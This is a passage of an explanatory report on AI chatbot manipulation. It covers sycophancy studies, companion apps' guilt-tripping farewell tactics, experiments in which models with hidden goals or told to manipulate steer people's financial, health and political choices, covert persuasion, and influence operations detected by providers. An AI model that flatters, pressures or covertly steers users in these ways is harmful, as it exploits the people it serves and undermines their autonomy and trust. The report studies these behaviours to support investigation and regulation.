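That is a fair description of what happened in training, which had no manipulator and no aim beyond pleasing users. The traces were a service-wide change in behaviour on a particular date and the company's own training and test records. But a litigator would look harder at the decision to release, which people made after being warned.

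### How current models do on sycophancy

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) have since repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had largely disappeared, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers was stronger than in the original research.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 38 models in short scenes, such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

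Parikh also tested how models respond to people who fish for agreement. Newer models were less likely to endorse a choice when the user added "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. When the user added "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by about 20 percentage points on average. This may be partly because "maybe" makes the claim more modest. Still, the result suggests that models resist hesitant users less than pushy ones, and hesitant users may need a second opinion most.

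A single score for sycophancy can be misleading. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven models judge the behaviour in 240 short moral stories. They then replayed each exchange with and without one line of pushback from the user, and counted how much more often the model changed its verdict when the line was there. Claude Opus 5 did not move. Other models responded to different kinds of pressure:

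| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer without giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. On these figures, sycophancy decreased when the user only questioned the answer but increased when the user stated an opinion. A regulator who receives a sycophancy score from a company should therefore ask what the simulated user said.

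The pressure also had far more effect on stories where the model had been undecided. Sonnet 5 was undecided on ten stories, and on those the user's opinion raised its rate of changing sides by 92 percentage points. Changing a verdict on a close moral question is not necessarily a mistake. But people tend to ask for advice when a decision is close, so an average over mostly easy cases probably understates how much their opinion will sway the model.

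AI models are still prone to sycophancy when they give personal advice. Cheng et al. (2026) found that eleven models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human respondents did. Stored user profiles can make some models more sycophantic, although OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Investigators should also save what they find straight away, because the version of the chatbot that prompted a complaint may no longer exist by the time the complaint reaches a lawyer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. It also found that the behaviour of one API endpoint completely reversed between two tests two months apart.

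### Can a model without intentions manipulate anyone?

On one view, manipulation must be intentional, so a model without intentions can malfunction or be used as someone's tool, but it cannot itself manipulate. Smith and colleagues write that manipulation often obscures the influencer's intentions, and they treat it as an open question how this works when the influencer is an AI system.

The comparison with a speedometer is less convincing for a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, which encouraged harmful choices only in susceptible users. A person who did that would seem calculating. Researchers often describe models this way, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition of sycophancy in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. But training that rewards approval can produce the same behaviour even if the model doesn't want approval.

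Some researchers look for something like an intention in the model itself. *CogManip* compares a model's private reasoning with what it tells the user, and *Unknown Unknowns* sorts manipulative behaviour into ten kinds of "hidden intentions". These approaches give investigators something to test, but they are weaker as proof of who is to blame. *CogManip* sets the hidden goal in advance, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

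Others focus on the company. Erickson, for example, places the duty of loyalty on the businesses behind the chatbot. This works well when a provider is trying to lengthen sessions or a deployer has written hidden instructions, but it doesn't settle what to do when the manipulation is accidental.

The remaining position is to ignore intention and look at the system's effects on people. Cheng et al. warn that "seemingly innocuous" engineering choices can have serious consequences, so a search for bad motives would miss such choices. This position is the most useful for protecting users. But it doesn't help much with assigning blame, and a court deciding on a punishment will usually want to know what the company knew.

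Much of the law already applies without proof of intent. In US federal consumer law, a practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, whatever the company intended. A defective design claim likewise depends on how dangerous the product is, not on what its designers wanted. Fraud, however, requires the accuser to prove a guilty state of mind. Security specialists do deal with accidents, but their usual methods start by assuming an adversary, and OpenAI's focus on malicious users shows how that can go wrong.

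A company's intentions can also change after training. In Cheng et al.'s experiments, sycophantic replies made people more eager to keep using the model, and Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers worry developers may have little incentive to fix the problem. A company that discovers sycophancy by accident and keeps it because usage is up is designing for engagement, so when it found out may matter more than anything that happened in training.

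### Matching the case to the framing

The table below rates how well each framing suits each kind of manipulation. The ratings are judgements, and particular facts could change them.

| Who is behind it | Security | Consumer protection | Product safety | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a model on other people | **Fits:** there is an attacker to detect and block | **Strains:** covers scams, but not most political influence or culprits out of reach | **Strains:** the outsider's misuse comes between the design and the harm | **Fails:** the outsider was never the victim's adviser |
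| An outsider corrupts a trusted system | **Fits:** the provider can find and remove the planted material | **Strains:** the seller may be liable, but the provider was deceived too | **Strains:** someone must show that a reasonable safeguard would have worked | **Fails:** the provider did not put its own interests first |
| The provider designs for engagement or sales | **Strains:** the company running the defences is the manipulator | **Fits:** a business is misleading its customers or treating them unfairly | **Strains:** works only if someone suffers a serious injury | **Fits:** the company puts its interests before the user's, if a court accepts that it owes a duty |
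| A deployer gives hidden instructions | **Strains:** the deployer is allowed to give instructions | **Fits:** the agency can demand the instructions | **Strains:** the provider and deployer can blame each other | **Strains:** suits a financial adviser better than a shop |
| Nobody intends it | **Fails:** there is no attacker to find | **Strains:** needs no intent, but does need a misleading or unfair practice | **Fits:** the question is whether the design was dangerous | **Strains:** there is no self-dealing unless the company keeps the fault because it pays |

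Suppose the supplement seller planted fake reviews, but a consumer agency assumes the provider took a commission. The agency demands the provider's advertising contracts, finds nothing about supplements and closes the case. The reviews stay online, and other companies' chatbots keep recommending the brand.

Investigators can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the pharmacy wrote the instructions but everyone suspects planted reviews, the case goes to the provider's security team, who could spend weeks searching for poisoned web pages while the pharmacy's chatbot keeps selling the supplement. An investigator could probably avoid both mistakes in an afternoon by putting the same question to the pharmacy's chatbot, the same model deployed elsewhere, and two or three rival models.

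## Measuring whether a chatbot manipulates people

Even when investigators know who is behind a manipulative chatbot, they still have to measure how often it manipulates people and what difference that makes to them. In the case of the woman who spent $400 on a sleep supplement, they could count how often the chatbot pushes the brand to measure its propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. They could also check whether people who consulted the chatbot bought more of the supplement than similar people who didn't. This would measure its efficacy, meaning how far a conversation changes people's beliefs or behaviour. It would also help to know the manipulation's reach, which here means how many customers ever ask the chatbot about sleep.

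### What each measure can prove

Propensity is the easiest to measure because testers need only transcripts, which they can generate before a product goes on sale. It suits rules about conduct, such as a ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay, because an agency can prove a breach with transcripts of the pleas. However, the number of pleas doesn't show whether any users stayed.

Claims of harm require evidence that the manipulation worked. Getting that evidence takes a comparison group, because some customers would have bought the supplement anyway. Even a good experiment measures only an average effect, so it can show that a chatbot increases supplement sales without showing that it caused this particular woman to buy one.

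Reach matters most to security teams, who protect whole populations. A message that sways 1% of 50 million readers is a much bigger threat than one that sways half of an audience of 200.

A claim of disloyalty depends on whose interests the company served. A high rate of replies that favour the company would be useful evidence, and the user might not have to show that the replies had any effect.

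### Pressure to stay on companion apps

In the audit that found Jessie's plea, De Freitas and colleagues measured companion apps' propensity to manipulate users. GPT-4o played the user in 200 chats with each app, sending a stock farewell after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then classified the replies to the farewell. PolyBuzz used a manipulative tactic in 59% of these replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%.

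The sixth app, Flourish, never tried to keep people from leaving. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no paid extras. One app is a small sample, but it shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave, which would help anyone who has to prove that a safer design was possible.

The experiment with Jessie then measured the efficacy of five of the tactics, against an average of 16 seconds after a plain goodbye.

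| Tactic | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time users stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Pleading, or implying that leaving is hurtful | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Describing physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds |

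The three most common tactics were also the three least effective. If a company had tuned its chatbot's farewells to lengthen sessions, the most effective tactics would probably have been the most common, so this is weak evidence that the tactics came from training or from the people who wrote the characters. A regulator who targeted the most common tactics first would also be leaving the most effective ones for later.

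The times may not reflect ordinary use, because the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes and the researchers had told them to say goodbye. In a hand-coded sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. People who have confided in a chatbot for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

These tactics also require the user to say goodbye, which doesn't happen in most conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish and 23% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and passed 50% among the longest, so the heaviest users are the most exposed.

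### Benchmarks and simulated users

A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations that lets testers compare models. DarkBench, from 2025, tests for dark patterns such as flattery and favouring a brand. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that DarkBench found these patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. Each DarkBench test is a single exchange, so it can't detect pressure that builds over a conversation.

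*CogManip* gives a model a goal the user cannot see and tests it in four-turn conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic questions and decisions where the rules are unclear. GPT-4o plays a user with a set personality and weaknesses. A version of GPT-4o then scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

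Of the thirteen models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged above 30. All four rank high for general ability, but GPT-5.4 ranked second for ability and scored lower than any of them, so a developer can apparently build a highly capable model that manipulates less. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so rerunning the test would be a better guide to choosing a model today than these scores.

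When the researchers also gave DeepSeek V3.2 goals such as keeping the user talking or making the user dependent, its score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 points. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the score fell by 1.41. Neither set of instructions made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A regulator who tests a model without its deployer's instructions could therefore assess GPT-5.4 accurately but misjudge DeepSeek.

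*CogManip* reports a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and a simulated user's resistance, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The simulated user was a language model following a character description that listed its weaknesses, so it may have given in because the role called for it. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, which hide most of the variation between conversations. These limitations make it uncertain whether testers can infer the effect on real users by counting manipulative tactics.

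Simulated users can also distort measurements of a model's propensity to manipulate. In Google DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues had the same model try to persuade both real and simulated people. When instructed to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies to real people and 64.5% of those to simulated people.

The automated judge is another weak point. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Those raters weren't a reliable standard either, because experts who reviewed some of these cases agreed with them no more often than chance. A company accused of manipulation based on such a count would have an obvious defence in the borderline cases.

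### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In the fullest study of the subject in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, with 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They ran nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants began by marking their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some people groggy and a gentler one that takes over an hour to work.

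The researchers then split them into three groups. One group read six information cards that favoured one side. Another chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as persuading them to favour the risky fund, but was told not to deceive them or make things up. The researchers call this non-explicit steering. In the third group, which received explicit steering, the model had the same kind of goal but was told to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

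Afterwards, participants marked their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment plan, or spend some of their bonus on a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

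The table shows how many people in each group changed sides, counting only those who had started on the opposite side, and how many committed money.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
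| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. After the cards, 153 did and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or 3.44. But 65% of people changed sides after talking to the model and 35% after the cards, so those who talked to the model were less than twice as likely to change sides. A litigator who quotes the odds ratio to a jury as if it meant 3.44 times as likely should expect the other side to point this out.

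In finance, the effects were large and clear, including the effect on money. In policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards and won more signatures for petitions, but the difference in donations could be chance. In health, only the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards, and neither version sold significantly more trials. The version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held.

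People may still be vulnerable to manipulation about their health. The health cards were presented as reviews from ordinary users and were more persuasive than the cards on other subjects, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick to its script. A different model, or the same one with a better script, might do much better.

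Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money when the topic was policy or health, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their beliefs less. An Indian regulator therefore can't assume that the results of a British test apply to Indian consumers.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

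In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. But the two versions changed almost the same number of minds and raised the same share of donations, so the higher propensity to manipulate brought no detectable gain in efficacy.

Some cues may put people off. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging another group or casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

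Ordinary argument may also account for most of the persuasion. The version with just a hidden goal was much more persuasive than the cards, even though over 90% of its replies contained none of the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it captures good arguments as well as manipulation. Someone claiming an injury from manipulation would also want a comparison with a model that argues for the same side using only sound evidence.

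The finding is limited to the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate did sometimes make the model more effective, so propensity is an unreliable guide to efficacy but not a useless one. A company therefore can't clear its chatbot of harm, and a regulator can't prove harm, by showing how often the chatbot uses guilt or fear.

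### How persuasive a chatbot can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how far open argument can persuade people by comparing leading models with skilled humans. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, or at the University of Oxford. The four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

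In most of the conversations, the persuader argued for a policy and the other person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI shifted ratings by about 14 points, ordinary online workers by 5, and professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament by about 7 each. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8, although they had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the same AI, they reached nearly 10.

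The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much people's views changed, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

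This complicates the line between persuasion and manipulation. The models had instructions to provide information, which resembles rational persuasion, but rational persuasion requires evidence that holds up when a person checks it, and few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Many half-true claims together could weaken someone's judgement without containing any of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

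In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7p over the neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21p, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting political change, but less so about immediate decisions, such as buying an annuity on the day of the conversation.

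Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so a test of one company's chatbot is poor evidence about another's.

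### Hidden argument in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that could search the web, write code and speak, and gave people a month to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups for eight weeks.

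One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of those users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views are spread. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

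Part of the problem was that the subject seldom came up. The researchers picked it because it connects with everyday talk about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the users had encountered it. They added economics stories and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of users still never encountered it. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Users who encountered the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after the open conversation. Users whose chats had more openings for the argument heard more of it but moved no further. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also easy to ignore.

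The users also partly noticed, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't use it any less during the study.

The results should ease the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by slipping remarks into unrelated conversations. To have more effect, the company would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch for outsiders who regularly put the same questions to the chatbot. But the researchers used only mild instructions and didn't change the model's training, so a company willing to go further might have more effect.

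The study is less reassuring about subjects that users bring up themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had similar hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. That moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and over half of the effect remained three weeks later. So hidden slant can change opinions when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. Shoppers ask about products and patients ask about treatments, which gives a seller an opening that the political chatbot lacked. The chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products had this opening.

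### Evidence from real users

The reach of political persuasion by chatbots depends on how often people talk to them about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude in the last full week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The analysis covers only one company's chatbot for one week and doesn't measure attempts to influence anyone. Chatbots together have hundreds of millions of users, so even rare kinds of conversation happen many times.

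Complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of count because people seldom recognise manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a tool that warns users about it, asking 150 people to flag manipulative replies as they planned a trip and researched a presentation. Four in five never flagged one. Those without the tool followed 72% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time.

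University of Zurich researchers studied real people more directly by running AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. This avoided the main weakness of laboratory studies, which is that participants may perform for the experimenter. It also meant that the users had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw. The AI made up life stories, so the study manipulated its subjects in order to measure persuasion. Google DeepMind's participants, by contrast, signed up for a study and learned the truth at the end of the session, and the users in the eight-week experiment knew they might encounter persuasive material.

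The Zurich results also may not hold elsewhere, because people join a debating forum to have their views challenged and may change their minds more readily there. An official who wants realistic evidence would do better to demand records of past conversations. This exposes nobody to new manipulation, though it raises questions about users' privacy.

### A small effect on ten million people

Suppose that 10 million people a year ask a shopping chatbot to help them choose between two equally good products, one of which costs $20 more. Without any steering, 30% would choose the more expensive one. The company gives the chatbot a hidden instruction to favour that product, and the share rises to 32%. Assume also that the instruction doesn't cause anyone to switch from the more expensive product to the cheaper one.

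That means 3.2 million people, instead of 3 million, buy the more expensive product. The extra 200,000 each waste $20, so the instruction costs consumers $4 million a year, or an average of 40 cents for each person who asked.

Suppose one of the buyers sues. Of the 3.2 million people who bought the more expensive product, 3 million would have bought it anyway. The chance that the instruction changed this buyer's choice is therefore about 6%, and a civil court usually requires it to be more likely than not. The buyer's testimony can't raise that chance, because the 200,000 people whose choice did change remember only comparing two products and picking one, and don't know that the instruction made the difference.

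A consumer agency is in a stronger position, since it can act on the $4 million without naming the people who lost it. It could also rely on propensity and prosecute the hidden instruction as misleading conduct, whatever its effect. A security team would interpret the same calculation differently if the instruction came from a foreign government and favoured a candidate. A shift of two points among 10 million voters is 200,000 votes, and which voters shifted wouldn't affect the result.

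The two-point shift is hard to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an experiment would need about 8,400 people in each group, several times as many as Google DeepMind had in any of its comparisons. The company that adopted the instruction would have that many customers in less than a day. If it compared sales with and without the instruction beforehand, it already has the best evidence of the effect.

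## Treating it as a security problem

When a foreign government or a criminal gang does the steering, nobody can demand its sales figures. Security teams watch for the attacker instead, using a routine adapted from computer security:

1. **Monitor** the places where an attack might appear, such as accounts on a chatbot service, social media and news sites.
2. **Detect** activity that looks coordinated or deceptive.
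3. **Attribute** it to someone, and state how certain that is.
4. **Disrupt** it by banning accounts, blocking websites or removing planted material.
5. **Disclose** what happened to the public.
6. **Share** details such as account names and web addresses, so that other companies and the authorities can look for the same people.
7. **Strengthen** the target against the next attempt.

The steps don't always come in this order. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. Scammers based in Cambodia were using ChatGPT to run romance and investment scams and to pose as the police. Publishing findings also helps other companies investigate. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report by its rival Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link two operations to the same actor.

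This is much faster than a lawsuit, since a provider can ban an account without proving an injury or even knowing the owner's name.

### Describing a campaign with DISARM

Investigators who share findings need common names for what they find. DISARM is a public catalogue of such names for information operations, which are organised efforts, usually by states, to influence an opponent's public or leaders. Researchers started it in 2019 under another name and modelled it on ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of hackers' methods. The European Union's diplomatic service has used DISARM to describe the foreign campaigns it tracks.

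DISARM divides a campaign into planning, preparation, execution and assessment. Each phase contains tactics, meaning the attacker's intermediate goals, and each tactic contains techniques for achieving it. The tactic "establish legitimacy", for example, includes the technique of posing as a journalist or a think tank. A companion catalogue lists countermeasures. If analysts in Paris and Lima both record a fake think tank, software can match the two entries, and a defender can look for the step where the campaign would be easiest to break.

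The catalogue describes campaigns that somebody planned, so most of its entries would not apply to a companion chatbot that learned in training to plead with its users.

### The Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned. The Russian group worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian group wrote mostly about the conflict between Iran and the United States. An analyst could enter them in DISARM roughly as follows:

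| DISARM tactic | Russian operation | Iranian operation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop content | Fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Long articles, and batches of comments in English and Persian |
| Establish legitimacy | A fake research centre, whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians | Seven invented journalists |
| Deliver content | Emails posing as a Peruvian education authority | Pitches to editors |
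| Drive offline activity | School events about Ukraine | None reported |
| Assess effectiveness | Reports to a superior | Internal reports |

The Russians connected to ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They used the chatbot mainly to write progress reports to an unknown superior, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains. Investigators of propaganda usually see only what a campaign publishes, but OpenAI could monitor the Russians closely because it could read what they were trying to do and what they believed they had achieved.

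NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the campaigns' operators exaggerated their impact by taking credit for events they hadn't caused, so OpenAI had to investigate the impact itself.

The evidence did not establish who was responsible. Some of it connected the Russian accounts to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Iranian activity appeared to be the work of a commercial firm for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the firm. This was enough to justify banning accounts, but sanctions or criminal charges would have required naming those responsible.

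OpenAI grades a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. A Category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform. Category 4 campaigns reach mainstream media, and in Category 5 a prominent person amplifies the message. Category 6 means a change of policy or a risk of violence. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5 and the Iranian one in Category 4, its first high-impact ratings.

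The Russian rating is based on one chain of events. The operators said that in May 2026 they used the fake education address to trick some Peruvian schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a wartime nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A Polish report on the event then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

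Between July 2025 and October 2026, the Iranian operation published almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of invented journalists. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the operation's own social media comments attracted few likes or replies. Follower counts measure how many people could have seen an article, and the Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spread, so neither shows whether anyone's opinion changed.

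Other recent operations did less well. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI thought the operation had reached relatively small audiences, and Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, gives the operation's rating as low Category 3. OpenAI also did not credit a Chinese campaign against American data centres with shifting public opinion.

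After the October bans, OpenAI passed information to the authorities. It did not name the outlets that had run the Iranian articles, but journalists identified some of them. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake writers, took down their author pages, while the posts on an open section of the American site Daily Kos stayed up. To guard against deception, editors could insist on a video call with unknown contributors, and schools could phone an authority before acting on emails sent in its name.

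OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The people they deceived were reading emails and articles, not talking to a chatbot. Monitoring caught customers misusing a model, but it would not necessarily catch a model manipulating its customers, because their accounts would look normal.

### Who does the work

Providers respond first because they can see the accounts, but each sees only what passes through its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence effort by Chinese law enforcement that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. No single company could follow all of that activity. Governments can add intelligence about the people involved, and only governments can impose sanctions or bring criminal charges.

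The United States has closed or cut many of the offices that do this work. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had succeeded the State Department's Global Engagement Center, accusing it of censoring Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts that would move the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center to other parts of her office.

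American intelligence agencies still collect information about foreign campaigns, but a provider or newspaper that discovers one has fewer offices to report it to. After OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center explained the operation to the public in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The institute's website had listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

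Several European governments have kept specialist bodies. France set up VIGINUM in 2021 to detect foreign interference online, and Sweden opened a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. Such bodies can also check a provider's work. Research by VIGINUM and others cast doubt on the impact rating OpenAI first gave a Russian operation, which the company covers in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

Britain's AI Security Institute tests what models can do, including whether they can out-argue champion debaters, and advises governments and companies. It was set up as a research body rather than a regulator, so it cannot order a provider to change a model.

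### Manipulation in providers' safety policies

Large AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which set out how dangerous a model may become before the company must add safeguards or withhold it. These policies mostly cover risks such as biological weapons and hacking, and companies have disagreed about whether the policies should also cover manipulation.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set four risk levels for persuasion. A "medium" model could write about as persuasively as a typical human, while a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed to not releasing a model that was still above medium once safeguards were in place. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion.

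In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy and said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Less than two weeks later, it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The persuasion category probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because it concerned how well a model could change people's minds, and the update's fault was agreeing with them too much. But models that out-argue champion debaters would surely be rated above medium, so the category might have mattered a good deal by now if OpenAI had kept it.

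Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold is a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's nine experiments on policy, finance and health show how much work it takes to measure even part of that. Anthropic's thresholds are also difficult to apply, as its inconclusive test of Mythos 5.1 showed.

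EU law separately requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks. A companion app that keeps people on it for an extra half-minute would fall far below a threshold meant for severe harm, and the small company that makes it may have no frontier safety policy.

### AI-induced psychosis as a test

Some people have lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots. This is informally called "AI-induced psychosis", though that is not a diagnosis. *Manipulating minds*, a study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the research organisation RAND, examines whether it could become a threat to national security. These cases are a good test of the security approach because most have no attacker.

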